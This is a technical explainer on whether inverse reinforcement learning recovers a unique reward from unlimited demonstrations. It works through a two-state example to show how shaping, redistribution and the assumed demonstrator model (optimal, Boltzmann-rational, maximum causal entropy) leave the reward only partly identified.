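# Do inverse reinforcement learning algorithms recover the same reward function from unlimited data?

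## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and what "the same reward" means

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Different IRL algorithms do not generally infer the same reward function, even from unlimited demonstrations, because the data show at most how the agent behaves, and many reward functions predict the same behaviour. Which one an algorithm returns depends on the model of the agent it assumes and on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it return one fitting reward function rather than another, such as a penalty on large values.

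### The parts of the problem

IRL builds on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Both model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A taxi driver crossing a city is an example.

A *state* s is the situation the agent is in, here the junction where the taxi is. An *action* a is something the agent can do there, such as turning left. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state s' after an action. For example, turning left might take the taxi to the station 90% of the time and to the ring road the other 10%, when the road is closed. A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. The driver might turn left at this junction 80% of the time and right 20% of the time. A *reward function* R assigns a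 number to each state, state-action pair or transition, such as −1 for every minute of driving and +20 for dropping off a passenger.

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 20 counts as 18 if it comes one step from now and as 16.2 if it comes two steps from now. The *value* of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from there:

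V^π(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …], starting in s and following π.

For the taxi, this is what the junction is worth to a driver who goes on driving in the usual way. The *action value* Q^π(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that first takes action a and only then follows π, so it gives the worth of turning left now and driving as usual afterwards. If the agent acts as well as possible after that first action, the result is the optimal action value Q\*, which satisfies

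Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q\*(s', a')],

where the maximum runs over the actions a' available in the next state. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q\* in each state.

IRL infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts from the reward and looks for a good policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the input to IRL as a Markov decision process without its reward, together with either the demonstrator's policy or recorded trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The output is a reward function that best explains the behaviour. Because the recordings contain no rewards, an algorithm also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a reward produces a policy. The simplest is the optimality model, in which the demonstrator takes only actions with the highest long-run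 value. Other common models allow for mistakes or randomness.

### Why people want the reward

A programmer who only wants a machine to copy a demonstrator can train a model to predict the next action from the current state, without inferring a reward. One reason to infer a reward is that rewards are hard to write by hand. Good driving means balancing speed, following distance, lane changes and much else, and few engineers could say how much weight each deserves. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known case in which researchers used IRL on recordings to learn an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used the learned reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

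This kind of imitation uses the reward only to produce a policy, so the reward need not be the true one. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

A policy records what a driver does on today's roads, so it may be of little use for predicting what the driver will do when a bridge closes, but the driver's dislike of delay presumably stays the same. For this reason, economists have long worked on dynamic discrete choice, a close relative of IRL. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and with so little variation that past data don't directly show how people respond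 to a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to predict the effects of other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise total tax revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A wrong reward that happened to fit behaviour under the old tax could have given a wrong forecast.

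Sometimes researchers use IRL to study the preferences themselves. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe to be the largest published application of IRL, in which researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of global route quality by 16 to 24%. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an inferred reward that misses the demonstrator's intentions can be tolerable when the goal is imitation, but not when the goal is to understand those intentions.

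### A two-state environment

An environment with two states, A and B, is enough to show most of what can go wrong. In each state the agent can choose "go to A" or "go to B", and it always ends up in the state it chose, which may be the one it is already in. The discount factor is 0.9. Because the action determines the next state, a reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of state and action.

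Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it chooses "go to B" and 0 whenever it chooses "go to A". Always going to B then earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so from either state, Q\* for "go to B" is 10. Q\* for "go to A" is 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the agent gets nothing now and can start going to B only at the next step. The optimal policy is always to go to B.

### What unlimited data means

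Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, separate IRL into the task of estimating the policy from observed actions and the task of inferring the reward from the policy. Estimation needs nothing more than counting. After N steps of observation, the estimate of the policy is

π_N(a|s) = (number of times the agent was in s and took a) / (number of times the agent was in s).

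If the agent visits every state infinitely often and its policy does not change, this fraction converges with probability one to the true π(a|s). Counting next states in the same way recovers the transition probabilities for every state-action pair that recurs infinitely often. In the two-state environment, an agent that chooses "go to B" 73% of the time in both states will keep visiting both A and B, so the observed action frequencies in each state will converge to 0.73 and 0.27.

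The recurrence condition can easily fail. For example, an agent that starts in A and always goes to B leaves A on the first step and never returns, so a recording of any length contains only one choice made in A. That one choice is not enough to distinguish an agent that always leaves A from one that leaves it 60% of the time. Many separate recordings that each start in A would solve this problem. Cao and colleagues ensure the condition holds by assuming that the agent gives every action some positive probability and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

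The infinite-data limit is the idealised case in which the agent's action probabilities are known exactly in every state the demonstrations reach. This removes sampling error, but the reward must still be inferred from the policy. More recordings cannot help with that inference, because the probability of any recording depends only on the starting state, the transition probabilities and the policy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, uses this fact to show that two differently motivated models of choice are statistically indistinguishable. Two rewards that lead to the same policy likewise produce the same distribution of data, however much is collected. Skalse and Abate accordingly model an IRL algorithm in the limit as one that converges to some reward whose predicted policy matches the observed one, without specifying which.

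### The zero reward and the origin of the problem

Cao and colleagues trace the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964, before it was called inverse reinforcement learning, whether someone observing an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost it minimises. Russell (1998) brought the question into machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, partly to model human and animal behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, showed that optimal behaviour does little to determine the reward, and offered three algorithms for choosing among the candidates. They argued for learning rewards because they considered a reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line Alexander (2018) quotes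 in *Learning from humans*.

The simplest case is a reward of zero everywhere. In the two-state environment, it makes all four action values zero, so "go to A" and "go to B" are equally good in both states. Under the optimality model, the zero reward therefore explains an agent that always goes to B, one that always goes to A, and one that tosses a coin. Any other constant reward also explains all three. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and addressed it by adding a preference for rewards that clearly distinguish the observed policy from the alternatives.

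Excluding constant rewards would still leave many that explain the observed behaviour. Cao and colleagues mention rewards that are zero for every action except the observed one in each state. If the observed action receives the same positive reward in every state, that reward function explains the behaviour perfectly whatever the amount, because no policy can collect more at any step. A behavioural model in which the agent's mistakes depend on the rewards does exclude the zero reward in most cases. With zero reward in the two-state environment, such a model would predict that the agent chooses each action equally often, but the model still allows many other rewards.

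### Four senses of "the same reward"

Whether two algorithms recover the same reward depends on how strictly "the same" is defined. The table compares the reward described above with three others in the two-state environment. "A→B" stands for choosing "go to B" in state A. The last three columns give the value, starting from A, of three policies: always going to B, alternating between the states, and always going to A.

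| Reward function | A→A | A→B | B→A | B→B | Always B | Alternate | Always A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 5.26 | 0 |
| Doubled, plus 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 70 | 60.53 | 50 |
| Entry bonus | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 5.26 | 0 |
| Exit penalty | 0 | 1 | −5 | 1 | 10 | −18.42 | 0 |

In the strictest sense, *equal numbers*, two algorithms agree only if they return the same four entries. By that standard, every row is a different reward. Hardly anyone needs such strict agreement, because the unit and zero point of a reward are usually conventions, like those of a temperature scale.

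A looser standard is *equality up to a constant or a positive scale*. The "doubled, plus 5" reward meets this standard. Doubling the rewards doubles every value, and adding 5 at each step adds 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 to every value, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The constant is harmless here because the process never ends. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, notes that constant shifts are harmless only when the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. For example, a taxi driver who earned an extra 5 for every minute on the road would have a reason to take a longer route.

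One can also require only *the same ranking of all policies*. The "entry bonus" reward gives 10 for moving into B, −10 for moving out, and 0 for staying put, whereas the original gives 1 for every step that ends in B. The values in the entry bonus row still match the original's exactly. Potential shaping turns the original into this reward by adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is a function of the state, here with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. In the discounted sum along any path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when potential shaping, positive scaling and successor redistribution can turn one into the other. Successor redistribution changes rewards across possible next states while keeping the expected reward of each state-action pair fixed. When each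 action has only one possible next state, as here, it can change only the rewards of transitions that never happen.

The weakest of the four standards is *the same optimal policies*. The "exit penalty" reward meets it, since always going to B is still best and still worth 10. But the two rewards rank suboptimal policies differently. The original puts alternating above always going to A, while the exit penalty puts it far below. Watching an optimal agent would not reveal this difference, because an optimal agent never follows either policy. The difference would matter if something prevented the agent from staying in B, or if someone used the learned reward to judge suboptimal policies.

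How close two rewards are numerically doesn't determine whether they meet any of the weaker standards. Skalse and Abate show this with Euclidean distance. The original reward and a copy multiplied by 1,000 rank every policy identically, even though they are about 1,413 apart. Copies multiplied by 0.01 and −0.01 are less than 0.03 apart but rank every pair of policies in opposite order. Arora and Doshi also reject comparing rewards directly. They recommend measuring how much value, under the true reward, an agent loses by following the policy derived from the learned reward instead of the demonstrator's policy. This requires knowing the true reward, so it suits tests in which the experimenter chose it. It also measures only success at imitation. The exit penalty would get a perfect score of zero against the original, although it reverses the order of two of the three policies in the table.

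## What unlimited demonstrations leave undetermined

With unlimited demonstrations, an IRL algorithm can determine the demonstrator's policy in every state the demonstrations visit. The remaining question is which rewards could have produced that policy, and it has an exact answer for each of the common behavioural models.

### Sorting rewards by the behaviour they produce

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of data as a function f. It takes a reward function and returns what an observer would see if an agent had that reward. If the true reward is R\*, the algorithm observes f(R\*), and with unlimited data a reasonable algorithm converges to some reward R for which

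f(R) = f(R\*).

The mapping f divides all reward functions into groups, with two rewards in the same group exactly when they produce the same observations. Skalse and colleagues call this division the *invariance partition* of f. The group containing the true reward is the compatible set, and any algorithm that assumes the right f returns a reward from this set.

The four rewards compared earlier in the two-state environment show how the groups depend on f. If f returns the optimal policy, all four belong together, because always going to B is the only optimal policy under each of them. Suppose instead that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, so that its action probabilities are a softmax of the optimal action values:

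π(a|s) = exp(βQ\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ\*(s, a')),

where the sum runs over all actions a' and β is a positive number. The higher β is, the more rarely the demonstrator takes an inferior action. With β = 1, the four rewards produce the following behaviour.

| Reward function | Optimal action in A and B | Boltzmann chance of "go to B" in A | Boltzmann chance of "go to B" in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | go to B | 73% | 73% |
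| Doubled, plus 5 | go to B | 88% | 88% |
| Entry bonus | go to B | 73% | 73% |
| Exit penalty | go to B | 73% | 99.8% |

Someone watching the Boltzmann-rational agent could tell most of these rewards apart. Only the original and the entry bonus remain in the same group.

The purpose of a learned reward can be described in the same way. Let g be whatever someone wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity of the data is harmless for that purpose if every two rewards with the same f also have the same g. Later calculations cannot distinguish rewards that gave the same result at an earlier step. For example, if two rewards produce the same policy, anything an algorithm computes from that policy will be the same for both.

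### The free function in the MCE model

The maximum causal entropy (MCE) model is a good place to see what is missing, because a single formula gives the whole compatible set. In this model the demonstrator chooses the policy that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) + λH(π(·|sₜ)))].

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward of taking action a in state s, averaged over the possible next states. H is the entropy of the agent's choice, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when the agent is certain to take one action and largest when all actions are equally likely. The positive number λ sets how much the agent values this randomness.

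Let V(s) be the highest total the agent can expect from state s, entropy included, and let Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s')]. Maximising over the action probabilities in each state gives

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ) and π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

Taking the logarithm of the second equation and substituting the definition of Q gives the reward:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')].

An observer who knows the policy, the transition probabilities, λ and γ can fill in everything on the right except V. One might hope that the policy at least narrows V down. Cao and colleagues proved that it does not. Take any function v of the state, put it in place of V, and define

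r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

An MCE agent with this reward will follow exactly the policy π, and its value function will be v.

To check this, suppose for a moment that v is the value function. Then Q(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s), and

λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) = v(s),

because the action probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the equation for the value function, and the formula for the policy returns π. It only remains to rule out a different solution. Let g(s) be the difference between some other solution and v, divided by λ. Cao and colleagues show that it must satisfy

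exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s')]).

In the state where g is smallest, the right-hand side is at least exp(γ min g), so min g ≥ γ min g. Since γ is less than 1, min g cannot be negative. The same reasoning in the state where g is largest shows that max g cannot be positive. The difference is therefore zero everywhere.

Suppose λ = 1 and an agent in the two-state environment chooses "go to B" 73% of the time in both states. The logarithms of its two action probabilities are about −0.31 and −1.31. Each row below uses a different v, and all four rewards produce this same behavior.

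| v(A) | v(B) | A→A | A→B | B→A | B→B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.31 | −0.31 | −1.31 | −0.31 |
| 13.13 | 13.13 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 13.13 | 3.13 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | −1.31 | −4.81 | 3.69 | 0.19 |

The second row is the original reward and the third is the entry bonus. The last row seems to discourage going to B, since it gives −4.81 for entering B and 3.69 for leaving. The agent goes to B anyway because B is worth 5 in future rewards and entropy, while A is worth 0. From A, moving to B yields −4.81 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.31, while staying yields −1.31. From B, staying yields 0.19 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.69, while leaving yields 3.69. In both states, "go to B" is better by exactly 1, as it is in every other row.

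Cao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the action value, which combines the immediate reward with the value of the next state. The policy shows how much two actions differ in value, but not how much of that difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from later rewards.

They also give a counting argument for the size of the gap. With n states and k actions, r(s, a) consists of nk numbers. The action probabilities in a state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only k − 1 independent numbers per state, or n(k − 1) in all. The shortfall is

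nk − n(k − 1) = n,

one free number for each state, and these are the n values of v. In the two-state environment the reward has four numbers, the policy supplies two, and two remain free. For a taxi driver in a city of 10,000 junctions with four actions at each, the reward would have 40,000 numbers, and a perfectly known policy would leave 10,000 of them open. One of the n degrees of freedom is only the addition of a constant to every reward, which comes from raising v by the same amount in every state. The others change how rewards in different states compare.

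### Three ways to change a reward

Behind these results are three ways of changing a reward: potential shaping, successor redistribution and optimality-preserving transformations.

*Potential shaping*, the addition of γΦ(s') − Φ(s) that turned the original reward into the entry bonus, accounts for everything the formula of Cao and colleagues leaves open. If v₁ and v₂ yield the rewards r₁ and r₂ for the same policy, subtracting one formula from the other gives

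r₂(s, a) − r₁(s, a) = γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s), with Φ = v₁ − v₂.

Under the MCE model, two rewards that depend only on the state and action yield the same policy exactly when they differ only by shaping averaged over next states. Kang traces this result to a 2002 economics paper by Magnac and Thesmar on dynamic discrete choice, which uses the same model of behaviour under another name.

The terms that shaping adds cancel along a path, so shaping lowers the value of a state s by Φ(s) under every policy. It lowers the value of every action in s by the same amount, so the differences between actions don't change. Adding a constant c to all rewards is the special case where Φ equals −c/(1 − γ) in every state. If the environment has a terminal state, where the process stops and no more reward arrives, Skalse and colleagues require Φ to be zero there, which rules out adding a constant.

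*Successor redistribution* changes the rewards of an action's individual outcomes but keeps their average fixed:

E[R₁(s, a, s')] = E[R₂(s, a, s')] for every state s and action a.

In the earlier taxi example, turning left leads to the station 90% of the time and to the ring road the other 10%. A reward of 1 for reaching the station and −4 for the ring road averages 0.5, and so does a reward of 0 for the station and 5 for the ring road. A driver with the first reward seems to want the station and a driver with the second seems to want the ring road, but both have the same reason to turn left and will drive identically. Cao and colleagues write the reward as a function of the state and action only, so this ambiguity does not appear in their formula. It matters when someone uses the reward in an environment with different transition probabilities.

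An *optimality-preserving transformation* keeps the optimal actions and nothing else. R₂ is such a transformation of R₁ if there is a function Ψ of the state for which

E[R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R₁. The definition works as a recipe. Choose any Ψ to serve as the new optimal value function. Give each optimal action exactly the expected reward that makes it worth Ψ(s), and give every other action any expected reward that makes it worth less.

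Suppose Ψ is 10 in both states of the two-state environment, where "go to B" is always optimal. "Go to B" must then earn 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 in each state, and "go to A" can earn anything below 1. Both "go to A" entries are 0 in the original reward. The exit penalty makes one of them −5, and −5,000 would also work. If Ψ(A) = 10 and Ψ(B) = 0 instead, the allowed rewards include the entry bonus. Shaping, redistribution and positive scaling all preserve optimal actions, so they are special cases of this transformation.

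### What each behavioural model leaves open

Skalse and colleagues proved exactly how much each of the common behavioural models leaves undetermined when the whole policy is known:

- An optimal policy determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations.
- A Boltzmann-rational policy with a known β determines it up to potential shaping and successor redistribution.
- An MCE policy with a known λ also determines it up to potential shaping and successor redistribution.

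The result for optimal policies assumes that the demonstrator takes *every* optimal action with some positive probability, so any action it never takes must be worse than the ones it does take. This rules out the zero reward for an agent that always goes to B, because an agent with zero reward would sometimes go to A. Without the assumption, an action the demonstrator never takes might be just as good as the one it takes, and the zero reward is again consistent with any behavior. Skalse and Abate proved that, if ties are broken in any other way, the demonstrator's policy is not always enough to determine even which policies are optimal.

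The result for the Boltzmann-rational model follows from a short calculation. Dividing the probabilities of two actions in the same state and taking the logarithm gives

log π(a|s) − log π(a'|s) = β(Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, a')).

The policy therefore fixes every difference between action values within a state, but not their overall level. Moving the level in state s down by Φ(s) leaves the policy unchanged, and it corresponds to shaping the reward with Φ. Once someone has chosen a level for each state, Q\* is known completely, and the expected reward of each action follows:

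E[R(s, a, s')] = Q\*(s, a) − γE[max Q\*(s', a')].

The data leave open only how that expected reward is split among next states, which is successor redistribution. The data leave one free number for each state, as in the MCE model, but the same policy can have quite different sets of compatible reward functions under the two models.

Both noisy models determine the scale of the reward only because the observer knows β or λ. In the MCE formula, doubling both λ and v doubles the reward but does not change the policy, because the agent still weighs reward against randomness in the same proportion.

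### Why noisy behaviour reveals more than perfect behaviour

An agent that makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than one that makes none, because in these models the frequency of a mistake depends on how much value the agent loses by making it. Under the original reward, leaving B lowers the agent's value by 1, and a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 leaves 27% of the time. Under the exit penalty, leaving B lowers its value by 6, and the same kind of agent leaves about once in 400 choices. An optimal agent never leaves B under either reward, so its behavior shows that leaving is worse than staying but not by how much.

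If each state has one optimal action, an optimal policy constrains the nk numbers in the reward only through inequalities, so it does not determine any of them or any equation between them. A Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy yields n(k − 1) equations.

Noise unrelated to the reward has no such benefit. Suppose a demonstrator takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks an action at random. An observer can identify the best action, but mistakes are equally common whether they reduce the reward by 1 or 1,000, so the observer learns no more than it would from an optimal demonstrator.

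Skalse and colleagues found the same pattern in data from a person choosing the better of two trajectories. If the person never errs, the choices reveal only the order of the trajectories' total rewards. If the person errs more often when the totals are close, following a softmax rule, the frequency of each choice also reveals how far apart the totals are. Skalse and colleagues caution that inferring these distances depends heavily on the precise form of the noise and on having infinite data.

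The same caution applies to demonstrations. An observer who infers a difference in value of 6 from a choice made once in 400 times is assuming that the softmax rule holds even for choices the agent rarely makes. The amount of data needed also grows exponentially with the difference in value. At β = 1, an agent would choose an action worth 20 less than the alternative about once in 485 million choices. The exact results hold in the limit of unlimited data, but no real set of demonstrations comes near that limit when differences in value are large.

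### Rewards that rank all policies alike

How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends partly on whether the compatible rewards rank policies the same way. Skalse and Abate's theorem, introduced earlier, shows that two rewards do so exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling.

Shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount, redistribution changes no policy's value, and positive scaling multiplies every policy's value by the same number, so none of these transformations can alter how policies rank.

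The other direction takes more work. For each policy, list how often it makes each transition, counting later transitions less according to the discount factor. The policy's value J is then the sum, over all transitions, of this discounted frequency times the reward, so J is linear in the frequencies. Skalse and Abate show that the frequencies of different policies fill out a solid region, with no gaps or isolated points, in a space of n(k − 1) dimensions. Two linear functions can order all the points of such a region alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant:

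J₁(π) = a·J₂(π) + b, with a > 0.

Scaling the second reward by a and shaping it to add b makes the two values equal for every policy. Skalse and Abate then count dimensions to show that rewards with equal values for every policy differ only by redistribution and by shaping that averages zero over the starting states. The rewards that these two changes can reach from a given reward form a flat space with nk(n − 1) + n − 1 dimensions. The rewards whose values match the given reward's for every policy form a flat space with the same number of dimensions. This second space contains the first, so the two are identical.

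The table sets this result beside the behavioural models. Its last column applies to the two-state environment, in which r(s, a) has four numbers.

| What is known | How the reward can still vary | Free dimensions out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy | shaping, redistribution | 2 |
| Ranking of all policies | shaping, redistribution, positive scaling | 3 |
| Optimal policy (one optimal action per state) | any optimality-preserving transformation | 4, within limits set by inequalities |

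Each row allows everything the row above it allows, and more. So if the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational or MCE, every reward in the compatible set ranks all policies in that environment in the same order as the true reward. For example, under the last reward function in the earlier table, which rewards the agent for leaving B, always going to B is still the best policy and always going to A is still the worst, as under the original.

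An optimal demonstrator's behaviour does not guarantee this, as the exit penalty showed. Skalse and Abate proved that in every environment except one with a single state and two actions, two rewards can have the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently. In the exception, knowing which action is better is enough to rank all policies, because the more often a policy takes that action, the better it is. The ranking is also determined in a larger environment if the demonstrator's behaviour shows that every action is optimal in every state, since all policies must then be equally good.

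### States the demonstrator never visits

All of this assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, but demonstrations show it only in the states the agent visits. Whether this matters depends on the behavioural model.

A state is *reachable* if some sequence of actions could lead to it from a state where demonstrations begin. A Boltzmann-rational or MCE agent takes every action with positive probability, so with unlimited demonstrations it eventually visits every reachable state. Skalse and colleagues proved that its trajectories then reveal as much about the reward function as its policy does, except that they place no constraint on the rewards of transitions that no demonstration could include. Skalse and Abate avoid this exception by assuming that all states are reachable, and point out that any unreachable states can be deleted.

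An optimal agent may stay away from states it could easily reach. Suppose that every demonstration in the two-state environment begins in B. Under the original reward an optimal agent stays in B for ever. It could go to A at any step, but no recording of any length will show what it would do there. Consider the following reward:

| Reward function | A→A | A→B | B→A | B→B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
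| Walled paradise | 100 | 0 | −900 | 1 |

Under the second reward, staying in A for ever is worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000, while staying in B is worth 10. But moving from B to A gives a reward of −900, and the 1,000 from staying in A is discounted to 900 because it comes one step later, so the move is worth nothing in total. An optimal agent that starts in B therefore stays there, as it would under the original reward, and the two rewards produce identical demonstrations for ever. If the agent were placed in A, it would go straight back to B under the original reward but stay in A for ever under the second.

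An observer who knew the whole policy could reject the walled paradise at once, because it gets the action in A wrong. To account for the extra freedom when only visited states are observed, Skalse and colleagues loosen the definition of an optimality-preserving transformation. The optimal actions must be the ones the demonstrator takes in the states it visits, but any set of actions may be optimal elsewhere. This leaves the rewards in unvisited states practically unconstrained but still limits the rewards for moving into them. If the paradise in A is worth 1,000, the reward for moving from B to A must be below 10 − 900 = −890, because otherwise the agent would have moved there.

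An agent that makes mistakes would expose the difference. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 and the walled paradise reward would leave B about once in 22,000 choices and, once in A, would almost never return. Under the original reward, the same agent would move between the two states frequently. By contrast, recordings of an expert driver who never takes a wrong turn don't show how to recover from one, however many journeys they cover.

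## How the assumed model of the demonstrator changes the answer

The set of reward functions compatible with a policy depends on the assumed model of the demonstrator's behaviour. Two algorithms that assume different models choose from different sets, so they can infer different reward functions even when both know the policy exactly, and more data will not remove the difference.

### The three models side by side

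The optimality model allows π(a|s) > 0 only if Q\*(s, a) = max Q\*(s, a'). The Boltzmann-rational model instead applies a softmax to βQ\*, and the MCE model applies one to Q/λ. The two kinds of action value differ in how they count the future:

Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q\*(s', a')]

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γλ log Σ exp(Q(s', a')/λ)].

A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator makes mistakes but values the next state as if it would act optimally from then on. An MCE demonstrator expects its later choices to be random too, and counts that randomness as a benefit. With k actions, the logarithm in the last formula makes the next state worth up to λ log k more than its best action, with the maximum reached when all the actions are equally good.

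Skalse and Abate use an example to defend the assumption that a demonstrator values randomness. A traveller can take a direct train or a route with several connections, which is slightly faster if every connection works and slower if one fails. A traveller who knows that mistakes happen may prefer the direct train. The entropy bonus roughly captures this preference because it favours situations in which many choices turn out well.

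Ng and Russell's original algorithms assume the demonstrator is optimal. Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 Bayesian algorithm assumes Boltzmann rationality. Ziebart's 2010 causal entropy method assumes the MCE model, as do later methods that build on it, such as adversarial IRL.

### One policy, three conclusions

Suppose a demonstrator in the two-state environment chooses "go to A" with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.5 in state B. The observer knows these probabilities exactly, sets β and λ to 1, and uses the true discount factor of 0.9.

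Under the MCE model, setting the free function v to zero leaves r(s, a) = log π(a|s). Under the Boltzmann model, the same logarithms fix only the differences between action values in each state. If the best action in each state has value zero, the reward is

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) − max log π(a'|s).

| Assumed model | A→A | A→B | B→A | B→B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCE | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
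| Boltzmann-rational | 0 | −1.39 | 0 | 0 |

Shaping cannot turn one of these rewards into the other, so the compatible sets it generates from them are different. The first row minus the second is −0.22 for both actions in A and −0.69 for both actions in B. Shaping adds 0.9Φ(s') − Φ(s), which changes the rewards for both actions in A by the same amount only if Φ(A) = Φ(B). But then it would change all four rewards by the same amount, so it could not produce different changes in A and B.

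The rewards also have different optimal policies. Under the Boltzmann reward, an agent in B can stay there forever or move to A and stay there, and both plans are worth 0. Under the MCE reward, staying in A gives a reward of −0.22 per step, or −2.23 in total after discounting, so moving from B to A at once is worth −0.69 + 0.9 × (−2.23) = −2.70. This is strictly better than waiting one step before moving, which is worth −3.12, or staying in B forever, which is worth −6.93.

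An algorithm that assumes the demonstrator is optimal gives a third result. The demonstrator takes both actions in both states, so both actions must be optimal in each state, and every policy must be equally good.

| Assumed model | Best action in A | Best action in B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | either | either |
| Boltzmann-rational | go to A | either |
| MCE | go to A | go to A |

The entropy bonus explains why the last two rows differ. The demonstrator chooses evenly between two actions in B, which gives an entropy of 0.69, compared with 0.50 in A. Its total discounted entropy is 5.74 starting from B and 5.48 starting from A. Under the MCE reward in the table, its total discounted reward is −5.74 from B and −5.48 from A. Reward and bonus therefore sum to zero from either state, so the demonstrator in B has no reason to prefer one state over the other. Ordinary reinforcement learning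 leaves out the bonus, so B has a lower value than A under the same reward. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator also gets no bonus, so it chooses evenly in B only if the two actions are worth the same.

In each state, the two rewards differ by the logarithm of the demonstrator's highest action probability there, which is log 0.8 in A and log 0.5 in B. When the highest probability is the same in every state, this difference is a constant and doesn't change the predicted behavior. In the earlier examples, the demonstrator chose "go to B" 73% of the time in both states, so the original reward fitted that behavior under either model.

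The recordings also cannot show which model is right, since both rewards reproduce the probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 exactly. With unrestricted rewards, both models can fit any policy that takes every action with positive probability. If the reward were already known, the models would be easy to tell apart. For example, an MCE demonstrator with the Boltzmann reward from the table would choose "go to A" 69% of the time in A and 36% of the time in B, because it favors B, where it can choose more randomly.

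According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that the reward and the behavioural model cannot, in general, be learned together by choosing the simplest pair that fits, because some of the simple pairs are degenerate. For example, a demonstrator who maximises a reward acts exactly like one who minimises its negative.

### The 2008 maximum entropy model in random environments

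The MCE model grew out of an earlier one, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied to whole trajectories. In a deterministic environment, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. For random environments, the usual version also multiplies by the chance of each transition:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(total reward) × Π P(s'|s, a).

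The effect of this formula on single choices appears when one works backwards from the end of the trajectory. With no discounting and a temperature of 1, the action values in the two models are

2008 model: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s')]

MCE: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s')].

If each action has only one possible next state, the two formulas are the same. When an action's possible next states differ in value, the first formula gives a larger result, so a demonstrator who follows it seeks risk.

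Suppose a taxi driver can choose between a safe road to a place worth 0 and a risky road that leads with equal probability to a place worth 5 or a place worth −5. Under the MCE model, both roads are worth 0, so the driver takes each half the time. Under the 2008 model, the risky road is worth log((e⁵ + e⁻⁵)/2) = 4.31, so the driver takes it 98.7% of the time. If the observed driver actually takes each road half the time, an algorithm based on MCE infers no preference between them. An algorithm based on the 2008 model infers a penalty of 4.31 for taking the risky road, because without that penalty the driver would take it much more often.

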